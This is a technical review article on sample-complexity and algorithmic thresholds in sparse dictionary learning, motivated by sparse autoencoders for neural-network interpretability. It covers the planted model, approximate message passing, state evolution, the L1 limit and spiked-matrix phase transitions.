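# Phase Transitions in Sparse Dictionary Learning and the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders

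## What it means to recover a sparse dictionary

Sparse dictionary learning is the problem of finding a set of vectors such that a weighted sum of only a few of them approximates any given sample in a data set. The vectors are called atoms, and together they form the dictionary. The weights for one sample, nearly all of them zero, are its sparse code. The problem first came up in models of how the visual cortex represents images. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, later applied it to activations, the lists of numbers that a layer of a language model computes for each word of a text. Suppose each list is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, with one direction for each property of the input that the model represents. The question is then whether the activations alone are enough to find those directions.

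Statistical physicists have worked out thresholds on the number of samples needed to recover a random dictionary. These thresholds depend on what counts as recovery and on how much computation is allowed.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

The idea that activations have this form is called the superposition hypothesis, and its standard statement is in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French, and it has its own direction in the space of activations. A layer with M dimensions can fit only M mutually perpendicular directions, but it can fit many more that are nearly perpendicular. Using these extra directions causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, every feature with an overlapping direction looks slightly active too. If features are rarely active, they are rarely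 active together, and a nonlinear function can filter out the small errors. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, using overlapping directions.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a stricter definition. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a stated kind can recover each feature to within a stated tolerance. The second condition can fail because a layer may not store some features at all, and no analysis of its activations can recover those features. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the toy model with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of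 them active at a time. In narrow layers, the features split into a group with directions of ordinary length and a group whose directions shrank almost to zero. Every feature got a direction only above a critical width, which grows roughly as k log(N/k) for k active features out of N.

For the features that are there, the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one wide hidden layer. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on eight billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. Given an activation vector y, the encoder computes a code

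f = ReLU(Wₑ(y − b_d) + bₑ),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, and the decoder computes a reconstruction ŷ = W_d f + b_d. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The squared error keeps the reconstruction close to the original. The other term, a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values in the code, favours codes with few non-zero entries. After training, the columns of W_d are the estimated atoms and f is the estimated code. The encoder is amortised, meaning that it computes each code in one fixed pass instead of solving a separate optimisation problem for each input. Bricken and colleagues call the SAE a "weak dictionary learning algorithm". They preferred it to stronger iterative methods because it scales to very large data sets and because they worried that a stronger method might extract features that the language model itself cannot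 access.

A low value of this loss does not show that the atoms are correct. Shi and colleagues stress that estimating feature values along known directions is a separate problem from identifying unknown directions, and that accurate reconstruction alone cannot distinguish between rival dictionaries that explain the same data. Real activations also come with no known dictionary to check the result against. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a weaker test, whether two training runs learn the same dictionary. Disagreement means that at least one run is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence because both runs could make the same mistake.

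### The planted model

Theorists avoid the difficulty by making up the data. They draw a dictionary and a set of codes at random, compute the samples, and then ask how well an estimator can recover the originals from the samples alone. The standard version is that of Kabashima, Krzakala and colleagues (2016), in *Phase transitions and sample complexity in Bayes-optimal matrix factorization*:

Y = FX + W.

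Y has M rows and P columns, and each column is one sample. F is the M by N dictionary, whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/N. X is the N by P matrix of codes. Its entries follow a Gauss-Bernoulli distribution, which means each is zero with probability 1 − ρ and Gaussian otherwise. W is Gaussian noise of variance Δ. The estimator is given Y and, in the most favourable case, the distributions of F, X and W, but not the matrices themselves.

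Three ratios describe the size of the problem:

- α = M/N, the number of dimensions per atom, which is below 1 for an overcomplete dictionary (one with more atoms than dimensions);
- ρ = k/N, where k is the mean number of active atoms per sample;
- γ = P/N, the number of samples per atom.

Kabashima and colleagues write π for the last of these. The calculations let M, N and P go to infinity together while the ratios stay fixed, which makes sharp thresholds possible. It also makes k grow with N, so "sparse" can mean that a fifth of all atoms are active in every sample. Kabashima and colleagues concede that their assumptions probably fail in any realistic problem, and real network activations do depart from them in several ways, but the model gives a benchmark with a definite right answer.

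Independent coefficients also rule out features that always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two such features without further assumptions. Their directions span a plane, and another pair of directions in that plane can reproduce the same samples with just as few active atoms.

Some ambiguity remains however much data there is. For any invertible N by N matrix U,

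FX = (FU⁻¹)(UX),

so the product alone leaves infinitely many factorisations open. Sparsity removes nearly all of them, because a U that mixes the rows of X fills in the zeros. What survives is a U that reorders the atoms, flips their signs or rescales them. A convention about the length of atoms, or a known distribution for their entries, settles the scale. Order and sign stay free. *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ⁴-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group* (2019) therefore counts a dictionary as recovered when an algorithm finds any signed reordering of it. There are N! × 2ᴺ of these, or 48 for a dictionary of three atoms. For interpretability the freedom is harmless, since nothing hangs on whether the direction for French is atom 17 or atom 4,032. In an SAE with a ReLU the codes cannot be negative, so flipping the sign of an atom would spoil the fit and only the order is free.

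Scoring an estimate therefore begins with matching its atoms to the true ones. F and X are then scored separately. Sakata and Kabashima (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Bayesian Optimal Dictionary Learning*, give all atoms the same length and use the mean squared error per entry. For the dictionary, this error is 0 when recovery is perfect and 2 when the estimate is unrelated to the true dictionary, because the squared distance between two perpendicular unit vectors is 2. For the codes, complete failure gives an error of ρσ², the same as guessing zero everywhere, where σ² is the variance of the non-zero coefficients.

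An SAE can recover the dictionary well but the codes less well. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data with 3,072 known atoms in 768 dimensions. They scored dictionaries by the average cosine similarity between matched atoms, and codes by the correlation between matched coefficients. A perfect score is 1 on both. A ReLU SAE scored 0.983 on the dictionary but only 0.833 on the codes. When they kept its dictionary and solved for each sample's code by optimisation, the code score rose to 0.975. This shows that the SAE had found the atoms and that most of the error in its codes came from its encoder.

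### Counting known and unknown numbers

A lower limit on the number of samples follows from simple bookkeeping. Take the case without noise, Δ = 0. The data consist of MP known numbers. The unknowns are the MN entries of the dictionary and the non-zero entries of the codes, of which there are about ρNP. Exact recovery needs at least as many known numbers as unknown ones:

MP ≥ MN + ρNP.

Dividing by N² turns this into αγ ≥ α + ργ, or γ(α − ρ) ≥ α. If α is larger than ρ, then

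γ ≥ α/(α − ρ) = 1/(1 − k/M),

where the last step uses ρ/α = (k/N)/(M/N) = k/M. If α is smaller than ρ, no number of samples satisfies the inequality.

The same result follows from counting what each sample contributes. Each sample supplies M numbers, and k of them are needed to determine its own code. The other M − k help determine the dictionary's MN entries, so P must be at least MN/(M − k). As k approaches M, this minimum grows without bound. At k/M = 0.9, it is ten samples per atom. When k is far below M, slightly more than one sample per atom satisfies the bound. γ does not depend on the number of atoms, so with k and M fixed, twice as many atoms need twice as many samples.

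For α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, the bound is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67 samples per atom. Suppose there are 500 dimensions, 1,000 atoms and 200 active atoms per sample. With 1,000 samples, there are 500,000 known numbers and 700,000 unknown ones. With 1,667 samples, the known numbers just exceed the unknown ones, by 833,500 to 833,400. Some older theorems required much more data. Sakata and Kabashima cite a uniqueness result, for sufficiently small k, that needs more samples than k + 1 times the number of ways of choosing k atoms out of N. Putting k = 200 and N = 1,000 into that formula gives a number more than two hundred digits long.

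The count omits the positions of the non-zero coefficients, which are also unknown. This doesn't matter in the noiseless case, because specifying the positions takes at most one bit per entry of X, while a single real number known exactly carries unlimited information. With noise, each measurement carries only finite information, so the bits needed to specify the positions do matter, and the sharp condition above applies only when Δ = 0.

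The counting bound is also only a necessary condition. Exact recovery fails below it because there is too little information, but many different dictionaries could still fit the data above it. However, Sakata and Kabashima's replica calculation puts the recovery threshold exactly at the bound.

### Possible, feasible, achieved

Whether a given number of samples is enough to recover a dictionary depends on the algorithm and the computing time allowed. Recovery may be possible with unlimited computing time, with an efficient algorithm, whose running time grows as a modest power of the problem size, or with an SAE, which is one particular algorithm. An SAE's success would show that recovery is possible in all three senses, but its failure would leave the first two open. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) presents its negative result as a measured shortfall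 and does not conclude that recovery was impossible.

Experiments by Choi and colleagues show how far the answers can diverge. Their largest synthetic setting has 12,288 atoms in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active per sample. The counting bound is roughly 13,300 samples. They used a million, about 75 times as many, and added no noise. With all atoms equally likely to be active, the dictionary score fell to 0.367 for the ReLU SAE and to 0.181 for a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients. A shortage of data relative to the counting bound cannot explain these scores. The lack of a workable algorithm cannot explain them either, because Choi and colleagues' own method, which solves for each sample's code by optimisation during training, recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in the same setting.

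To study what is possible in principle, theorists use Bayes' rule. Given the data, it assigns a probability to every candidate pair of F and X:

P(F, X | Y) ∝ P(F) P(X) P(Y | FX).

The posterior distribution gives high probability to pairs that the assumed distributions were likely to produce and whose products fit the samples. The Bayes-optimal estimator is the posterior mean, because the mean minimizes expected squared error. Sakata and Kabashima prove that when atoms have a fixed length, the best estimate is the posterior mean rescaled to that length.

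Because the order and signs of the atoms are arbitrary, the posterior assigns each candidate dictionary the same probability as its copy with all signs flipped, so the plain average is zero. Sakata and Kabashima avoid this by requiring the entries of each atom to have a positive sum and sorting the atoms by that sum. Kabashima and colleagues instead give the estimator an infinitesimal amount of information about the true F.

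No estimator can beat the Bayes-optimal one on average, so the information-theoretic threshold is the value of γ beyond which the Bayes-optimal error drops to zero, or to a low level if there is noise. Computing the posterior mean exactly requires an integral over all the entries of F and X, which is infeasible for large problems. How well an efficient algorithm can do depends on how the Bayes-optimal error drops.

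As samples accumulate, the error changes continuously through a second-order phase transition but jumps at a first-order one. The jump occurs because a small group of candidates close to the truth competes with an enormous group of poor ones. With few samples, the poor candidates hold most of the posterior probability because there are so many of them. Each additional sample counts against them, and at the transition almost all of the probability shifts to the group near the truth. But the poor candidates remain a local optimum for a range of sample sizes above the transition. An algorithm that starts with no information starts among them, and small improvements don't lead it to a better solution. Water can similarly stay liquid below its freezing point when no crystal has formed to start the ice.

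With still more samples, this local optimum disappears, and the algorithm can get from an uninformed start to the truth. The value of γ at which this happens is the algorithmic threshold, which physicists also call the spinodal. The hard phase is the range between the two thresholds, where the data determine the answer but no known efficient algorithm finds it. Kabashima and colleagues locate this gap by running their algorithm, approximate message passing, from two starting points, one uninformed and one at the true F and X. If both runs end with the same error, the algorithm is as good as the Bayes-optimal estimator. If the errors differ, the optimal error is that of the group of candidates with the greater posterior weight.

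According to *Statistical physics of inference* (2015), first-order transitions always bring computational hardness, and second-order ones do not. *Typology of phase transitions in Bayesian inference problems* (2018) describes "hybrid-hard" phases, in which an efficient algorithm still does better than guessing but falls short of the optimum. In dictionary learning, this could mean that the algorithm learns atoms that point in roughly the right direction but never recovers them exactly.

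The information-theoretic threshold limits every method, while the algorithmic threshold applies to a particular algorithm. Other efficient algorithms are believed to stop at the same threshold, but *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (2022) calls this a conjecture, and a better algorithm would shrink the hard phase.

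## Recovering sparse codes when the dictionary is known

Suppose the dictionary F is known and only the codes are missing. The samples have nothing in common except the dictionary, so one can now work on them one at a time. The number of samples drops out of the problem, which for a single sample is

y = Fx + w.

This gives M equations for N unknown coefficients, of which about k = ρN are non-zero. Engineers call this problem compressed sensing. For them, x is usually an image or a radio signal, F describes the measuring device, and the aim is to recover x from few measurements.

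The limit on recovering codes with a known dictionary also constrains dictionary learning. Kabashima and colleagues calculated how many samples message passing needs to learn a dictionary with half as many dimensions as atoms from noiseless data. The number grows without bound as the density ρ approaches 0.317, because at that density the algorithm can no longer find the codes even when it is given the dictionary.

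In principle, much denser codes are recoverable. Without noise, one could try every set of k atoms and check whether some linear combination of them equals y. If M is larger than k, a wrong set almost never passes this check, so exact recovery is possible whenever α > ρ. But the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of atoms, so the search is infeasible for a large dictionary.

### Approximate message passing

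Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009), in *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, introduced a fast alternative, approximate message passing (AMP). When the entries of F have variance 1/N, the algorithm starts from x⁰ = 0 and repeats three steps:

rᵗ = y − Fxᵗ + bₜ rᵗ⁻¹

uᵗ = xᵗ + (1/α) Fᵀrᵗ

xᵗ⁺¹ = ηₜ(uᵗ)

The first line computes the residual, the part of the sample that the current code leaves unexplained, and adds a multiple of the previous residual. This multiple is the memory term, which physicists call the Onsager term. The second line compares the residual with every atom and corrects each coefficient accordingly. The third line applies a scalar function η, the denoiser, to each entry separately, pulling small values towards zero. The memory coefficient bₜ is 1/α times the average slope of the previous denoiser over the N entries of uᵗ⁻¹, and b₀ is zero.

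In the first pass, uⁱ for atom i is the true coefficient xᵢ plus interference from every other active atom that overlaps with it, which is a consequence of superposition. Each overlap is a random number with variance of about 1/M. With k active atoms and coefficients of unit variance, the interference has variance k/M, and it is close to Gaussian because it is a sum of many small independent terms. At α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2 its standard deviation is 0.63, which is large compared with typical coefficients of size 1. An SAE's encoder makes only one pass, so it has to work with interference of this size. AMP subtracts the part of the signal it has already reconstructed, so in later passes the interference comes only from the remaining errors.

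The memory term is needed because the estimate depends on F after the first pass. The current value of coefficient i enters the residual, which changes all the other coefficients, and these changes affect coefficient i in the next pass. The effect along each path back is weak, but the effects of all M paths add up. Without the memory term, the errors would depend on the matrix that multiplies them, and the Gaussian description would fail.

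Full message passing avoids the echo by keeping a separate estimate of each coefficient for each of the M equations, computed without that equation. This takes MN numbers. Leaving out one equation changes little, however, so a first-order approximation is enough. For equation μ and coefficient i, the separate estimate is roughly

xᵢ − (1/α) η′(uᵢ) F_μi r_μ,

where η′ is the slope of the denoiser and r_μ is the previous residual. Now multiply by F_μi and sum over all coefficients. The first part gives the ordinary product Fx. In the second part the squares F_μi² average to 1/N, so the sum is 1/α times the average slope times r_μ, which is exactly the memory term. AMP therefore removes the echo with N + M numbers instead of MN.

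### State evolution

With the echo gone, each entry of uᵗ behaves like the true coefficient plus independent Gaussian noise. One number, the mean squared error per coefficient Eₜ, is then enough to follow the algorithm:

τₜ² = (Δ + Eₜ)/α

Eₜ₊₁ = 𝔼[(ηₜ(X + τₜZ) − X)²]

Here X is a random coefficient from the true distribution, Z is a standard Gaussian variable and 𝔼 is the average over both. The recursion, called state evolution, starts at E₀ = ρ, which is the error from guessing zero everywhere when the non-zero coefficients have unit variance. AMP recovers the code exactly if the recursion falls to zero. Otherwise, AMP's error levels off at the positive value where the recursion stops.

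In simulations by Donoho and colleagues, state evolution predicted AMP's error and its numbers of false alarms and missed coefficients at each iteration. The predictions did not hold for the same algorithm without the memory term, which failed at densities where AMP succeeded, however carefully they tuned it.

State evolution has been proved for matrices with independent Gaussian entries. According to Ranasinghe, Takahashi and de Abreu (2026), in *On the State Evolution of Approximate Message Passing with Discontinuous Denoisers*, the theorem holds for a fixed number of iterations as the problem grows, and requires denoisers without jumps. This excludes hard thresholding, which keeps large entries unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The usual memory coefficient is wrong for such denoisers because it is based on their average slope, which misses the jumps. Ranasinghe et al. proved that state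 evolution holds again if the coefficient also includes, for each jump, its size times the probability density of the denoiser's input at that point. Their proof assumes some noise and jump positions fixed in advance.

### Soft thresholding and the L1 limit

The choice of denoiser determines how dense a code AMP can recover. Soft thresholding sets every entry smaller than a threshold θ to zero and moves every other entry towards zero by θ. Once AMP with this denoiser has stopped changing, its code minimises

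½‖y − Fx‖² + λ‖x‖₁

for some λ that depends on θ. To see this, write n for the number of non-zero entries in the code. The average slope is n/N, so the memory coefficient is n/M, and the first line of the algorithm gives y − Fx = (1 − n/M)r. The other two lines require (1/α)Fᵀr to equal θ times the sign of each non-zero coefficient and to be no larger than θ in size elsewhere. Together these are the conditions for a minimum, with λ = αθ(1 − n/M). In the noiseless problem λ shrinks to zero, and what remains is L1 minimisation, which picks the code with the smallest sum of absolute values among all codes that reproduce the sample.

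The limit of this method follows from state evolution close to the solution. Set θ = cτ and let τ be small. An active coefficient is then far above the threshold, and its squared error is τ² from the noise plus c²τ² from the shift. An inactive coefficient contributes only when the noise exceeds the threshold. The error shrinks from one iteration to the next if

α > ρ(1 + c²) + 2(1 − ρ)[(1 + c²)Φ(−c) − cφ(c)],

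where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(−c) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below −c. The best c makes the right-hand side as small as possible. At α = 0.5 this is about 0.88, and the largest possible ρ is 0.193.

At that point, noise in the active coefficients accounts for 0.193 of the available 0.5, noise that passes the threshold in the inactive coefficients accounts for 0.159, and shrinkage accounts for the remaining 0.148. Soft thresholding subtracts the same amount from a coefficient of 3 as from one of 0.3, even though the larger one is clearly active. A lower threshold would reduce this bias but let through more noise.

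Donoho and colleagues derived an equivalent formula. It agreed to numerical precision with the Donoho–Tanner line, the limit for L1 minimisation that earlier work had proved from the geometry of random polytopes. Kabashima, Wadayama and Tanaka derived the same limit by the replica method in *A typical reconstruction limit of compressed sensing based on Lp-norm minimization* (2009), and found ρ = 0.19284 at α = 0.5. They also tested the theory at ρ = 0.5 with a million trials at each of several sizes between 10 and 30 coefficients. Extrapolating the results to infinite size gave a critical α of 0.83165, compared with the predicted 0.83129.

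The L1 limit doesn't depend on how large the non-zero coefficients are, and *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of a Typical Reconstruction Limit of Compressed Sensing* (2010) finds the same line for every rotationally invariant class of random matrices. Knowing that all coefficients are non-negative, as in a ReLU SAE, helps because noise can then produce false alarms on only one side. The factor 2 in the condition becomes 1, and the limit at α = 0.5 rises to about 0.28.

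### Using the true distribution

If the distribution of the coefficients is known, the best denoiser is the posterior mean, the average of X given the noisy value u. For Gauss-Bernoulli coefficients with unit variance it is

η(u) = p(u) · u/(1 + τ²),

where p(u) is the probability that the coefficient is active:

p(u) = ρ𝒩(u; 0, 1 + τ²) / [ρ𝒩(u; 0, 1 + τ²) + (1 − ρ)𝒩(u; 0, τ²)].

Here 𝒩(u; 0, v) is the density at u of a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v. For ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.2, an input of 1 is almost certainly an active coefficient, and the denoiser returns 0.96. An input of 0.3 is probably noise, and the denoiser returns 0.04. Soft thresholding with θ = 0.3 returns 0.7 and 0 for the same inputs. As τ shrinks, the posterior mean barely changes large coefficients, and its error approaches ρτ². So near the solution, the error keeps shrinking whenever α > ρ, which is the limit for any method.

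AMP with this denoiser still falls short of that limit, because it may never get near the solution. In early iterations the noise is large and many active coefficients are too small to stand out from it, so the denoiser removes only part of the error. The remaining error can produce just enough interference to keep the noise at the same level. Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistic Reconstruction in Compressed Sensing*, found that for ρ = 0.4 this happens below α ≈ 0.59. They ran the algorithm on a signal with 15,000 entries, and the error levelled off at a positive value below this threshold and went to zero above it, as state evolution predicted. The number of iterations grew without bound as α approached the threshold.

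L1 minimisation has no such trap. With soft thresholding, the error after each iteration is a concave function of the error before it, so if small errors shrink, errors of every size do. The limit of L1 therefore comes entirely from bias and false alarms near the solution. At the transition, the error of L1 changes continuously, while the error of AMP with the posterior mean jumps.

The limits without noise, for Gauss-Bernoulli coefficients, are as follows:

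| Method | Largest ρ at α = 0.5 | Active atoms out of 1,000, in 500 dimensions | Smallest α at ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 minimisation | 0.193 | 193 | 0.75 |
| AMP with the true distribution | 0.317 | 317 | 0.59 |
| Unlimited computation | 0.5 | 500 | 0.4 |

The middle row depends on the distribution of the non-zero coefficients. When they cluster tightly around 1 and −1, Krzakala and colleagues found that AMP reaches the α = ρ limit for densities above about 0.8. AMP usually does slightly worse when it assumes the wrong distribution. In one example, where the coefficients were exactly 1 or −1 but the denoiser was built for Gaussian coefficients, L1 did slightly better than AMP in a narrow range. When the coefficients were Gaussian, however, AMP could estimate the density, mean and variance as it ran, and its threshold didn't change.

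Krzakala and colleagues also got AMP close to α = ρ by changing the matrix. They divided it into blocks and gave one block of coefficients enough measurements to be easy to recover. The solution then spread from this block to its neighbours. This method requires choosing the matrix, which is possible when designing measuring equipment but not when decoding a neural network's activations, where the dictionary is fixed. It also doesn't help L1, because L1's errors come from the penalty itself.

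### The optimal error as a theorem

The best achievable error follows from a formula for the mutual information between x and y, a measure of how much the sample reveals about the code. For very large matrices with independent Gaussian entries, the mutual information per coefficient is the minimum over E of

I(X; X + τZ) + (α/2)[ln(1 + E/Δ) − E/(Δ + E)], with τ² = (Δ + E)/α.

The first term is the information that a single noisy coefficient carries about its true value. Setting the derivative to zero gives the fixed-point condition for state evolution with the posterior mean. AMP can therefore stop at any flat point of the curve, and it stops at the first one it reaches as E decreases from ρ. The Bayes-optimal error is the value of E at the lowest point, which may be elsewhere on the curve.

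The limit α = ρ also follows from the formula. When the noise Δ is tiny, a solution with an error of the same order as Δ has a value of about (ρ/2) ln(1/Δ), while a solution with a large error has a value of about (α/2) ln(1/Δ). The accurate solution has the lower value exactly when ρ < α.

Physicists first derived this formula with the replica method, which is not rigorous, but the formula has since been proved. Takeuchi (2025), in *Generalized Orthogonal Approximate Message-Passing for Sublinear Sparsity*, summarises the proofs as showing that AMP with the posterior-mean denoiser is Bayes-optimal when state evolution has a single fixed point. The results for a known dictionary are therefore much more secure than those for dictionary learning, where Kabashima and colleagues present their formulas as conjectures.

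Ordinary AMP often fails to converge when the matrix's entries are not independent. Variants called orthogonal AMP and vector AMP correct for the matrix's singular values, but they require a matrix inversion or decomposition. Separate state evolution theorems cover these variants for a class of rotationally invariant matrices.

Noise makes exact recovery impossible, but it can also eliminate the gap between AMP's error and the optimum. Krzakala and colleagues found that for Gauss-Bernoulli coefficients with ρ = 0.4 and Δ = 0.0001, AMP still ends with a much larger error than the optimum over a range of α. At Δ = 0.001 this range disappears and AMP is optimal for every α, though its error may be large. The sharp transition disappears for every density at about Δ = 0.00078, which at ρ = 0.4 corresponds to a noise amplitude of only about 4 per cent of the signal's.

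### Very sparse codes

So far the fraction of active atoms has stayed fixed as the problem grows. If it shrinks instead, the number of dimensions needed grows much more slowly than the number of atoms. For L1 the reason is again the threshold. It has to exceed the noise on nearly all of the inactive coefficients, which requires c² to be about 2 ln(N/k). The shrinkage of the k active coefficients then dominates the error, and the condition for recovery becomes roughly

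M > 2k ln(N/k).

Donoho and colleagues state this limit with ln(N/M) in place of ln(N/k). The two forms agree to leading order but differ at realistic sizes, where the full condition is more accurate. For 12,288 atoms with 60 active, as in the largest synthetic experiment of Choi and colleagues, the full condition requires about 430 dimensions for a random dictionary. Their data had 768 dimensions, so L1 minimisation should comfortably recover such codes once the dictionary is known.

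The logarithm also appears in the information-theoretic limit when there is noise. Specifying which k of N atoms are active takes about k ln(N/k) units of information. If each measurement can carry at most C units at the given noise level, recovery needs at least about k ln(N/k)/C measurements. According to Takeuchi (2025), this is the exact leading-order requirement when all non-zero coefficients have the same value. Without noise, M > k measurements are still enough in principle.

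Recent theorems cover sublinear sparsity, where k goes to infinity but more slowly than N. Earlier work proved an all-or-nothing result for AMP with a Bayesian denoiser and Gaussian matrices: the error vanishes if and only if the ratio of M to k ln(N/k) is above a threshold. Takeuchi extended orthogonal AMP to this regime and proved that it can reach the same threshold with a wider class of matrices if the non-zero coefficients are bounded away from zero.

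This threshold is strictly higher than the information-theoretic one, so a gap between AMP and the optimum remains even for extremely sparse codes. Takeuchi (2026), in *Direct and Converse Theorems in Estimating Signals with Sublinear Sparsity*, investigated whether the denoiser causes this gap. He studied the denoising step alone, adding noise of variance σ²/ln(N/k) to a sparse vector. If all the non-zero coefficients have size u, the error can vanish when σ² < u²/2, because the active coefficients then exceed the largest noise values expected among N/k inactive ones. He proved that above this value no estimator does better than guessing zero, as long as k grows slowly enough relative to N. The denoiser already used in AMP achieves the same limit, although it treats each coefficient separately. In simulations, a more elaborate denoiser did better on the denoising step when the noise was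 low, but using it in AMP did not improve the algorithm's performance, which suggests that the gap comes from another part of the algorithm.

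## Theorems for matrices of low rank

When the dictionary is unknown too, an estimator has to find both factors of the product FX from the same data. Mathematicians have proved the physicists' predictions for this problem when the number of atoms stays fixed while the numbers of dimensions and samples grow. The simplest case has a single atom:

Y = √(λ/M) uvᵀ + Z.

Here u is the atom, with one entry for each of the M dimensions, and v holds its coefficients in the P samples. Z is Gaussian noise with variance 1. The entries of u and v also have variance 1, and mean 0 unless stated otherwise. In this section λ is a signal-to-noise ratio, not a sparsity penalty. Statisticians call this the spiked model because one direction, the spike, stands out from the noise.

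Much of the theory starts from a symmetric version with one unknown vector x of n entries:

Y = √(λ/n) xxᵀ + Z.

Each entry of the signal is about √(λ/n) in size, far smaller than the noise, so x has to be estimated from all the entries of Y together. The sign of x cannot be recovered, so error is usually measured as the mean squared error in estimating the products xᵢxⱼ. Estimating every product as zero gives an error of 1. At any finite λ, some error remains even with unlimited computation, so these results concern partial recovery, unlike the noiseless counting bound for dictionaries.

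### The spectral transition

The standard method is principal component analysis (PCA), which estimates x by the eigenvector of Y with the largest eigenvalue. With noise alone, the eigenvalues of Y/√n fill the interval from −2 to 2, called the bulk. The signal alone has a single non-zero eigenvalue, √λ. Their sum has an eigenvalue z above the bulk only if

√λ G(z) = 1,

where G(z) is the average of 1/(z − μ) over the eigenvalues μ of the noise. The plain average is correct because x has no special relation to the noise, so it overlaps about equally with all the noise's eigenvectors.

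For Gaussian noise, z = G + 1/G, and G falls from 1 at the edge of the bulk towards 0 far from it. The equation therefore has a solution only if λ is greater than 1, namely z = √λ + 1/√λ. The slope of G at this point gives the squared cosine of the angle between the top eigenvector and x, which is 1 − 1/λ. At λ = 2, the top eigenvalue is 2.12 and the squared cosine is 0.5. At λ = 4, they are 2.5 and 0.75. When λ is below 1, the top eigenvalue stays at 2 and its eigenvector has a vanishing overlap with x.

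This is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché (BBP) transition, named after the mathematicians who proved it for covariance matrices in 2005. It happens when the signal's own eigenvalue is 1, half the largest eigenvalue of the noise. The signal can still produce an outlier because the top eigenvector combines x with directions in which the noise happens to be large.

With P samples in M dimensions, the transition becomes a threshold on the number of samples. PCA starts to find the atom when λ²P/M exceeds 1, so halving λ quadruples the number of samples needed. Miolane (2018), in *Phase transitions in spiked matrix estimation*, gives the squared cosine above the threshold as

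(λ²a − 1)/(λ(λa + 1)), with a = P/M.

At λ = 1, PCA needs more than one sample per dimension to learn anything, and three samples per dimension give a squared cosine of 0.5.

### Improving on the eigenvector

PCA makes no use of the distribution of the entries beyond their variance. AMP can use all of it, by applying a denoiser between multiplications by the matrix:

xᵗ⁺¹ = (Y/√n) fₜ(xᵗ) − bₜ fₜ₋₁(xᵗ⁻¹).

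The coefficient bₜ of the memory term is now the average slope of fₜ, and the best choice of fₜ is again the posterior mean.

State evolution follows a single number q, the average product of the estimated and true entries. Multiplying the estimate by Y/√n gives √λ q xᵢ in position i, plus Gaussian noise. With the posterior mean, the average squared entry of the estimate is also q, so the noise has variance q. The signal-to-noise ratio for one entry is therefore λq²/q = λq, and

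qₜ₊₁ = 1 − mmse(λqₜ),

where mmse(s) is the smallest possible mean squared error in estimating a number X from √s X plus standard Gaussian noise. The error on the products is 1 − q².

If the entries of x are Gaussian, mmse(s) = 1/(1 + s), and the recursion converges to q = 1 − 1/λ. PCA has exactly this accuracy and is optimal in this case. If the entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, AMP is more accurate than PCA. At λ = 2, PCA has an error of 0.75, and solving the recursion numerically gives an error of about 0.62 for AMP.

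Knowing the distribution does not help AMP get started. When s is small, mmse(s) is about 1 − s for any distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the recursion becomes qₜ₊₁ ≈ λqₜ. A small overlap grows if λ is above 1 and dies out if λ is below 1, the same threshold as for PCA. An overlap of exactly zero never grows, so AMP needs an initial estimate with nonzero overlap, which the top eigenvector can supply. *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning* (Montanari, 2026) reviews proofs that an algorithm of this kind reaches the predicted accuracy in time of order n² log n. No other method that alternates a fixed number of multiplications by Y with functions of the entries can do better.

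### The three phases for a sparse signal

For a sparse signal, the best possible estimator can succeed at noise levels where both PCA and AMP fail. Lesieur, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2015), in *Phase Transitions in Sparse PCA*, give an example where a fraction ρ = 0.1 of the entries of x are standard Gaussian and the rest are zero. They fixed the signal strength and varied the noise variance Δ, so λ = ρ²/Δ.

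| Phase | Noise variance Δ | λ | Best possible estimator | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | above 0.0153 | below 0.65 | no better than guessing | no better than guessing |
| Hard | 0.0100 to 0.0153 | 0.65 to 1 | finds the signal | no better than guessing |
| Easy | below 0.0100 | above 1 | finds the signal | as good as the best |

The error jumps at both boundaries. An accurate solution already exists at Δ = 0.0161, and AMP stays near it if started from the true signal, but this solution has most of the posterior weight only when Δ is below 0.0153. Runs of AMP on a single random matrix with n = 20,000 agreed closely with state evolution.

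For signals whose entries are zero or one of two opposite values, *Fundamental limits of symmetric low-rank matrix estimation* (Lelarge and Miolane, 2016) found that a hard phase appears only at densities below about 0.09. At higher densities, PCA begins to work as soon as any method can. Asymmetry can also create a hard phase. When each entry takes one of two values and the rarer value has probability 0.05, the best estimator succeeds from λ ≈ 0.6, while AMP again needs λ > 1.

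The transition to the easy phase can also be less simple than the table shows. Miolane's notes include an example with P samples and an atom with 15 per cent non-zero entries, at λ = 1. PCA and AMP both begin to work at one sample per dimension, slightly more than the best estimator needs. But over a range of larger sample sizes, AMP remains far less accurate than the optimum, which makes this a hybrid-hard phase. The example also covers dictionary learning, where the codes are sparse instead of the atom, because the model treats the two factors alike and rows and columns can be exchanged.

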